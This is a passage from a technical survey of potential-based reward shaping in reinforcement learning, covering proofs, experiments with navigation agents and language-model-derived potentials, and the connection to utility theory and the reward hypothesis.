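r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q is the shaped learner's table. Moving Φ(s′) out of the maximum gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the shaped learner's error. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, the gap stays Φ(s), and the argument repeats at the next step.

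The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This condition holds for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, one that sometimes picks at random instead, and a Boltzmann-rational agent. It fails for an agent that explores whenever all its estimates are below some fixed number. The proof also requires both learners to use the same learning rate and a separate table entry for each state and action. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa, and concludes that a designer who uses a table can drop the shaping rewards and start the estimates at the potential.

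### How a potential affects exploration

If a Q-learner keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably, its estimates converge to Q⋆ from any starting values. If it explores too little, they may never converge to Q⋆.

Suppose an agent in the three-state example always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties in favour of the direct route. With all potentials at 0, it goes direct, its estimate for that route rises towards 1, and it never tries anything else. With Φ(A) = 1.8 and Φ(B) = 2, which are the optimal values, the agent behaves as if all three actions started at 1.8. It goes direct once, lowers that estimate to 1.4, and takes the detour from then on. A potential of 3 at both A and B also leads it to the detour, because trying an action lowers its estimate until the detour's is the highest.

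So adding the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state can decide whether this agent finds the optimal policy, although it doesn't change which policy is optimal. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. The time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic.

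Random exploration reduces the effect of a bad potential but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent picks an action at random one time in ten, so it tries the detour about once in 30 episodes. With α = 0.5 and potentials of 0, it needs four tries before its estimate for the detour exceeds 1. With Φ(B) = −10 it needs seven, or about 210 episodes instead of 120. This estimate leaves out what the agent learns about B by gambling.

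### Neural networks and the scale of rewards

Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values. Changing the network's output for one state also changes it for others, and Wiewiora's proof no longer applies. Wiewiora left this case for future research, but suggested that shaping might help an agent with a limited representation of the state.

Many algorithms train one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate V. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has learned exactly V − Φ, its errors are the same as they would be without shaping. But the critic first has to learn V − Φ. This is easy if Φ is close to V, since little is left to learn. It may be hard if Φ depends on information that isn't in the critic's input.

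The size of the potential also matters. Müller and Kudenko limit their learned potential to 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Terminal states have a potential of 0, so the shaped reward for the last step is 1 − Φ(s), which is at least 0.1. With a limit of 2, that reward could be as low as −1. The optimal policy would be the same, but the agent could be penalized the first time it reached the goal.

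Positive rescaling changes the policy of an entropy-regularised learner, as an earlier section showed, and it does the same for language models trained on human preferences. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual training objective as the reward minus a weighted penalty for moving away from a reference model. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty.

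Some algorithms remove the scale of the rewards before learning. GRPO, which many researchers use to train language models, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying all rewards by 10 then has no effect. However, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds another reward after this normalisation, and the size of that reward does affect learning.

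### Navigation with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how different potentials affect learning. The guarantee holds for all of these potentials, up to a small error from the time limit. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In the other, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The barrier changes from episode to episode. The agent has 324 steps to reach the goal and earns more for arriving sooner. It has no memory and sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it. They trained it with PPO, which trains a policy and a critic, using a discount factor of 0.99.

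The two main potentials are both −1 at the start and rise towards 0 near the goal. One uses the straight-line distance, ignoring barriers, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around them. The program computes both from the full map, which the agent never sees. Each condition had 10 runs of 3 million steps, 160 runs in all, and the researchers fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance.

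The table shows the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. The number in brackets is how many of the 10 runs never learned the task.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
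| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, though the evidence for an improvement over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, the agent soon learned to avoid the lava but often couldn't find the opening. With the larger view, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential can lead into the lava. In the wall task with the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower (p = 0.002).

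Both potentials also led to more deaths early on. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. This happens because terminal states have a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying is still never optimal, because every episode that ends at the goal or in lava collects the same discounted shaping total of 1. But an untrained agent has no estimate of what it gives up by dying.

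A separate problem arises because the shaping reward contains more than progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracket measures progress. The last term comes from discounting and is added at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, it is 0.01, and the agent receives it even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. Without discounting, these rewards add up to about 3.24 over an episode of 324 steps spent near the start, compared with about 0.1 over an episode that reaches the goal in 20 steps. They cancel out in the discounted return, like the waiting bonus in state B. But PPO learns from sums over short stretches of an episode, and in this study also from rewards rescaled according to their recent size.

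This seemed to explain the three failures in the wall task with the smaller view. Those agents looped until time ran out, and their failed episodes collected an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

To test the explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the small per-step reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still never learned, and the average score was 0.61, no better than the 0.65 before the shift. The shift also makes the agent lose about 0.92 on the final step, because the potential is now highest next to the goal. The per-step term therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that a critic with a small view may be unable to learn V − Φ, or that rescaling the rewards may interfere, but they tested neither.

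They also found no clear sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less. The study covers two small tasks and one set of PPO settings. Since the potentials contain information from the full map, the study cannot separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of that information.

### Potentials from language and vision models

Several papers from 2026 use a pretrained model to estimate how much progress an agent has made. Whether the shaping theorem applies depends on how the program turns these estimates into a reward.

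The theorem does cover Müller and Kudenko's system, described in the previous section, as long as the program handles the end of an episode correctly. The learner also receives an entropy bonus for acting randomly, but shaping does not change which policy is optimal under that bonus. The researchers tested the system on simulated robot arms that open doors, press buttons and operate a kitchen, with five runs per task. The vision language models chose the right image in 48% to 75% of comparisons, while always naming the same position would have scored 49.5%. Shaping improved on the plain reward in every task, though only slightly in the two where the model did no better than chance. When the researchers added the model's preferences directly to the reward instead of using them as a potential, agents did about as well in two tasks but learned worse policies in three others.

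A further test replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Learning became faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. Below 50%, the agents started more slowly than without shaping but still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong.

Hounwanou and colleagues have a language model split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They use the score as a potential and present a proof that errors in it never change the optimal policies. But their formula uses the same subgoal to score both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, so the sum no longer telescopes when the subgoal changes. If the score is 1 for a finished subgoal and 0 for the next one, the agent gains a potential of 1 that is never subtracted, so it keeps a bonus for each subgoal. Using the new subgoal's score for the state the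 agent enters would fix this.

Their numerical check, on an example with three states, has a similar gap. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the optimal value should fall from 0.9 to −0.1 by the theorem. They report 0.71, and the difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the terminal state, whose potential should have been 0. The optimal policy stayed the same in all four cases they tried, but a non-zero terminal potential can change it in other cases. They did not measure how shaping affects learning speed, because they switched shaping off in their training runs to save computation.

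In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from the theorem. They train language agents on household and science tasks in simulated environments. A pretrained model places the agent's situation on a ladder of milestones built from the task description and one successful example, and this position gives a potential from 0 to 1. They compute shaping rewards with γ but discount the return by γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. This is the mismatch of discount factors from an earlier section, and it leaves a positive weight on the potentials of later steps. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the weights on successive later steps are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so an action earns credit for progress that soon follows it.

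Their formula also keeps the potential of the last state, so the best policy can change even at ρ = 1. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise gets 80% of the way. With γ = 1, the first scores 1 and the second 1.28. The seven models tested judged progress fairly accurately, on average picking the situation with more progress 92.5% of the time and the right milestone 74.7% of the time. Agents trained with these potentials succeeded more often than agents trained on outcomes alone in every configuration that Zhao and colleagues compared.

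Kim and Yun score proof steps with a proof checker, Lean, instead of a model's judgement. A language model writes a formal proof as a series of steps called tactics, and Lean reports the first one that fails. Every tactic in a correct proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1. Kim and Yun describe potential shaping as a "normative model" for these scores and claim no formal guarantee. They note that the scores of any single proof can be written as differences of a potential, but this is true of any list of numbers, and the theorem applies only if one potential works for all proofs. With these scores, the starting state would have to have a potential of −5 for a correct proof with five tactics, and 0.4 for a failed proof of the same length with its first error in the third tactic.

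The scores still helped somewhat on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. One model solved 56.7% of them within 64 attempts before this training, 57.9% after training on whole-proof outcomes alone, and 59.2% after training on both signals. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, the figures were 19.1%, 19% and 19%.

*TACO* (2026), on language models that use tools, similarly treats the theorem only as a "soundness argument" for the form of its signal. The signal for a tool call has the form of a potential difference at γ = 1, but the program applies it to groups of whole trajectories after normalisation, and the potential is only an approximate value estimate. Wang and colleagues, whose language models write reward code directly, do not claim that the optimal policy stays the same, since nothing forces that code to be a potential difference.

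## How does this compare with the uniqueness of utility functions?

If a person can compare all lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that only the scale and zero point of their utility function are arbitrary. A reward function also has an arbitrary scale, but it has a separate arbitrary zero point for each state, and these zero points are the potentials.

### What preferences over lotteries determine

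A lottery gives each possible outcome a known probability. The theorem concerns a person whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
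- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.

Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form λu + b, with λ > 0.

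The usual proof constructs the utility function. In the three-state example, suppose the outcomes are the trajectories from A, and a person values them by their returns. If the detour has a utility of 1 and a gamble that lands in C has a utility of 0, the direct route has a utility of 5/9, because the person is indifferent between taking it for certain and a lottery with a 5/9 chance of the detour and a 4/9 chance of the gamble that lands in C (5/9 × 1.8 = 1). If the detour had been assigned a utility of 1.8 instead, the utilities would have equaled the returns.

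Preferences between outcomes that are certain determine much less, because any increasing function of the utility preserves their order. Skalse and colleagues bound this freedom for a person who ranks all possible pieces of trajectories without error, including single steps and the empty piece. In every environment, the ranking stays the same under positive rescaling and under changes to rewards on impossible transitions. On possible transitions, any change that preserves the ranking must keep the order of the individual rewards and keep zero rewards at zero. In the three-state example, the direct route's reward can be anything between 0 and 1.8 without changing the ranking, so rescaling is not the only freedom. A reward of 1.9 keeps the order of the individual rewards (0, 1.9 and 2) but changes the ranking by putting the direct route above the detour.

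### A zero point for every state

Skalse and Abate showed that only potential shaping and positive rescaling preserve preferences over all lotteries between trajectories. The utility theorem explains where the potential comes from.

Suppose that, for each state s, two rewards R₁ and R₂ rank all lotteries over infinite trajectories from s the same way, where a trajectory can be any sequence of states and actions. Let G₁ and G₂ be the corresponding returns. The proof has three steps.

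1. Apply the theorem to each state separately. For every trajectory ξ from s, G₂(ξ) = λ(s)G₁(ξ) + b(s), with a positive λ(s).

2. Compare neighbouring states. If ξ moves from s to s′ by action a and then continues with ξ′, its return is the first reward plus γ times the return of ξ′. Therefore

 R₂(s, a, s′) + γ[λ(s′)G₁(ξ′) + b(s′)] = λ(s)[R₁(s, a, s′) + γG₁(ξ′)] + b(s).

If we change ξ′ and keep the first step, only the two terms with G₁(ξ′) change, so λ(s′) = λ(s). If all trajectories from s′ have the same return, λ(s′) is arbitrary and we can set it equal to λ(s). All states therefore share one λ.

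3. Cancel the terms with G₁(ξ′). This leaves

 R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + b(s) − γb(s′),

 which is rescaling plus potential shaping with Φ = −b.

For instance, shaping with Φ(B) = −10 adds 10 to the return of every trajectory from B, so it doesn't change the ranking of lotteries over those trajectories.

Comparisons between trajectories with different starting states remove this freedom, because they require the constants b(s) to be equal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, if a person compares all lotteries over possible trajectories, the potential must have the same value in every starting state. The potential can still vary in other states, and rewards on unreachable transitions can take any value.

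Including trajectories that stop early restricts the allowed transformations even further. The empty trajectory has a return of 0 under every reward, so b must be 0. In the example, the trajectory that goes from A to B and stops has a return of 0 under the original reward and −9 after shaping with Φ(B) = −10, while the full trajectory through B to C has a return of 1.8 under both rewards.

| Lotteries that the person compares | What remains free in the reward |
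|---|---|
| Those that policies produce in one known environment | Rescaling, potential shaping, redistribution |
| All lotteries over endless trajectories, one starting state at a time | Rescaling, potential shaping |
| The same, with trajectories from all states mixed | Rescaling, constant shift |
| The same, with trajectories that stop early | Rescaling |

### Why policies reveal less than lotteries

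The first row of the table allows the most freedom because policies can produce only some of the lotteries. Four trajectories start at A: the direct route, the detour, the gamble landing in B, and the gamble landing in C. The lotteries over these four outcomes form a tetrahedron, but the ones policies can produce form only a triangle inside it, because the two outcomes of the gamble always have equal probability.

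This is why redistribution doesn't change the ranking of policies. With the earlier payments of 10 for landing in B and −10 for landing in C, a gamble certain to land in B would be worth 11.8 instead of 1.8, but no policy can guarantee landing in B.

Considering every environment adds many lotteries, but not all of them. For example, no environment can guarantee that the same action in the same state leads first to one state and later to a different one.

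### Which preferences produce a reward?

So far the person's utility has been the return of some reward function. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Rewards for single steps require an axiom beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Three papers each add such an axiom and use the uniqueness of utility to derive the reward.

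Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. The first four of his seven axioms amount to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
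- Dynamic consistency: if an agent prefers one plan to another for what follows an action, it still does so once it has taken the action, before it learns where the action has led.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

Dynamic consistency means that utility before the action and expected utility after it rank the same plans in the same order. By the uniqueness theorem, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

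U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R(s, a) is the reward, and the multiple Γ(s, a) is a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as horizon continuity holds. Economists had earlier concluded that it could not, because they considered an agent that repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that such a sequence may be impossible. In chess, for example, White cannot keep repeating its opening pawn move.

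Pitis gives an example in which one fixed discount factor is not enough. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back up. Walking forever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that end on the low path. With these utilities, a fixed discount factor of 0.9 gives the middle path −20 and the high path −30, which reverses their order.

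Suppose, for illustration, that an agent on the middle path gets a utility of 80 if it jumps at once, 70 if it walks one more step and then jumps, and 0 if it walks there forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so walking forever is worth −2/0.1 = −20 instead of 0. A discount factor of 0.875 on the middle path and a reward of 0 per step fit all three utilities.

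Pitis's utility is unique up to scale and one added constant b, because his agent also compares prospects with different starting states. Adding b to the utility adds b(1 − Γ(s, a)) to each reward. If the discount factor Γ is fixed, every reward shifts by the same amount.

Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1 there is exactly one reward on states and actions whose optimal values equal the utilities of the best behaviour, namely

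R(s, a) = U⋆(s, a) − γE[U⋆(s′)].

This is the optimality-preserving formula with the true utilities as the new value function. It keeps the optimal policy but can rank other policies incorrectly, as it does in the cliff example.

### Memoryless, additive and path-oblivious preferences

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* starts from lotteries over finite trajectories. Its memorylessness axiom requires that preferences about the future not depend on the path by which the agent arrived. The utility of a trajectory that begins with transition t and continues with τ is then

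u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The proof is again the uniqueness theorem: adding t at the front preserves the ranking of continuations, so it can only multiply their utilities and add a constant.

Memorylessness alone doesn't give a plain sum of rewards. Suppose a task has two stages. A good first stage is worth 2 but damages the robot, so that later rewards count for a tenth. A poor first stage is worth 1 and does no damage. The second stage is worth 5 if good and 4 if poor. Two good stages are then worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, less than the 1 + 4 = 5 from two poor ones.

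A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out by forcing all multipliers to equal 1. Under additivity, swapping the opening of a trajectory inside a larger lottery changes no preference. Ordinary discounting still fits if it is interpreted as a chance of stopping after each step.

Path-obliviousness is an even stronger condition, under which only the starting and final states matter. The paper contrasts chess and tennis, where only the result counts, with gymnastics and diving, where the performance matters. Under path-obliviousness, utility takes the form φ(s′) − φ(s), an undiscounted potential difference. This difference can be the entire goal because the trajectories end in different states.

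The rewards are unique up to positive rescaling, which rules out shaping, because the lotteries include empty trajectories and mix starting states. Under additivity, preferences over lotteries from one starting state are enough to determine the rewards up to that rescaling. The utility of any later segment of a trajectory is the utility of the path up to the segment's end minus the utility of the path up to its start.

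### One axiom for several kinds of discounting

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defines goals independently of the environment, as preferences over lotteries on finite histories of observations and actions, without specifying which histories are possible. One policy is better than another if its histories are preferable at every length from some point on. This criterion covers discounted, episodic and average reward.

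The added axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that putting a transition t in front of two histories A and B shrinks the gap between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. To express this without utilities, it requires indifference between two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

In the three-state example, suppose t is the step from state A to state B, history A is the move from state B to state C, worth 2, and history B is empty. With γ(t) = 0.9, the first lottery is worth 1.8/1.9 and the second is worth (0.9 × 2)/1.9, which is the same.

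Setting history B to the empty history turns the axiom into u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. The reward is unique up to positive rescaling, and the preferences determine γ.

The paper proves that the axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. The second equivalence, however, holds only if γ(t) is above 0, because γ(t) = 0 makes all continuations equally good, even if the person prefers one of them when comparing them on their own.

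| | Axiom beyond the utility axioms | Factor on later rewards | Freedom in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency, plus two on policies | Γ(s, a), can exceed 1 | Rescaling and one added constant |
| *Utility Theory*, memoryless | Memorylessness | m(t), any positive number | Rescaling |
| *Utility Theory*, additive | Additivity | 1 | Rescaling |
| *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* | Temporal γ-indifference | γ(t), from 0 to 1 | Rescaling |

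### Goals that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the hypothesis by taking the environment as given and asking whether some reward on single steps can express a task. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each kind, they find tasks that no such reward can express.

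One example has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies choose different actions in the two states. If both acceptable policies are optimal, each action is optimal in each state. Any combination of optimal actions is optimal, so the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both states, are also optimal. The same problem arises in a grid world for the task "always move in the same direction".

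Weakening the requirement helps in some cases but not all. Abel and colleagues also consider rewards that only need to rank every acceptable policy above every other policy. Suppose three of the four policies are acceptable, and the fourth takes action 2 in both states. No reward makes exactly those three optimal, but giving action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in each state ranks them all above the fourth.

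It doesn't help in the original example if the agent passes through both states whatever it does. Each policy's return is then the sum of a part from each state, so the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the other two. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the other two.

Another example asks for a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can make a difference to the return there.

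An algorithm can efficiently check whether some reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the requirements are linear inequalities. The algorithm looks for the reward that maximises the gap in expected return between the acceptable policies and those that differ from one of them in a single action. If the largest gap is 0, no such reward exists. Abel and colleagues ran this test on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

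They also prove that a reward can exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses the task in all of them. So a designer who does not know the transition probabilities may be unable to write a reward for a goal, even if they could write one for each environment separately.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* explains both counterexamples as violations of its assumptions. The unreachable state violates the assumption that policies with identical histories are equally good, which is also one of Pitis's axioms. The task of choosing different actions violates temporal γ-indifference, because which action is better in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. A factor γ(t) can shrink the difference in value between two continuations but cannot reverse their order.

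Memory solves this problem. If the state records the agent's first action, a reward for then choosing the other action expresses the task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* likewise gives a policy ordering that rewards on single steps cannot induce but reward machines can. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory of past events.

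### Objections to the axioms

Completeness excludes people who cannot compare two goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that cannot be compared. Finding goals incomparable differs from being indifferent between them, since someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable may be unwilling to choose between them by tossing a coin. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* concedes the distinction and points to a 1962 theory by the economist Robert Aumann that drops completeness.

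Independence is the most disputed axiom. Many people violate it in experiments, as in the Allais paradox, where they give extra weight to certainty. One reply is that human mistakes in pursuing goals do not show that the goals are irrational. This reply doesn't cover limits that a designer imposes on purpose. Suppose the agent in the three-state example should maximise its return but enter B at most half the time. The designer prefers the direct route to always taking the detour, which breaks the limit. If each option is mixed equally with the direct route, the preference reverses, which violates independence. The mixture with the detour now meets the limit and is worth 1.4, while the direct route is worth 1. The best policy chooses each route with probability one half. A reward can make the two actions tie, but then every mixture of them is optimal.

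According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, such constrained problems do not always fit the paper's notion of a goal. An appendix suggests this is because what is best after some history should not depend on what might have happened but didn't. Once the coin flip has selected the detour, the agent is certain to enter B, so a limit applied from that point on would forbid the detour. Ignoring what might have happened is a reasonable requirement for a single agent with a single task, but it is less convincing for someone who runs many robots and cares what share of them pass through B.

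Risk aversion raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus c times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If c is above 2, the second policy scores higher, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward.

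The paper's remedy is again to add the past to the state, which lets a reward make that policy optimal. But the preferences still violate independence. With c = 1, the designer prefers 10 for certain to 0 for certain, yet prefers 0 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0, which scores 5 − 25 = −20.

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. If no gain in speed could justify any risk of an accident, a robot taxi's designer has no break-even accident probability. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* drops continuity and keeps completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness. The reward then becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority, and the multiplier on later rewards becomes a matrix.

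Using lotteries as a source of information also raises a practical problem. Pitis doubts that people can judge a bare trajectory, because one that risked disaster and escaped could be judged good for its outcome or bad for its risk. Prospects avoid this ambiguity because they include everything that could have happened. But he concedes that people can hardly express preferences between prospects, because an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state. Such choices would leave each state's zero point, and therefore the potential, undetermined.
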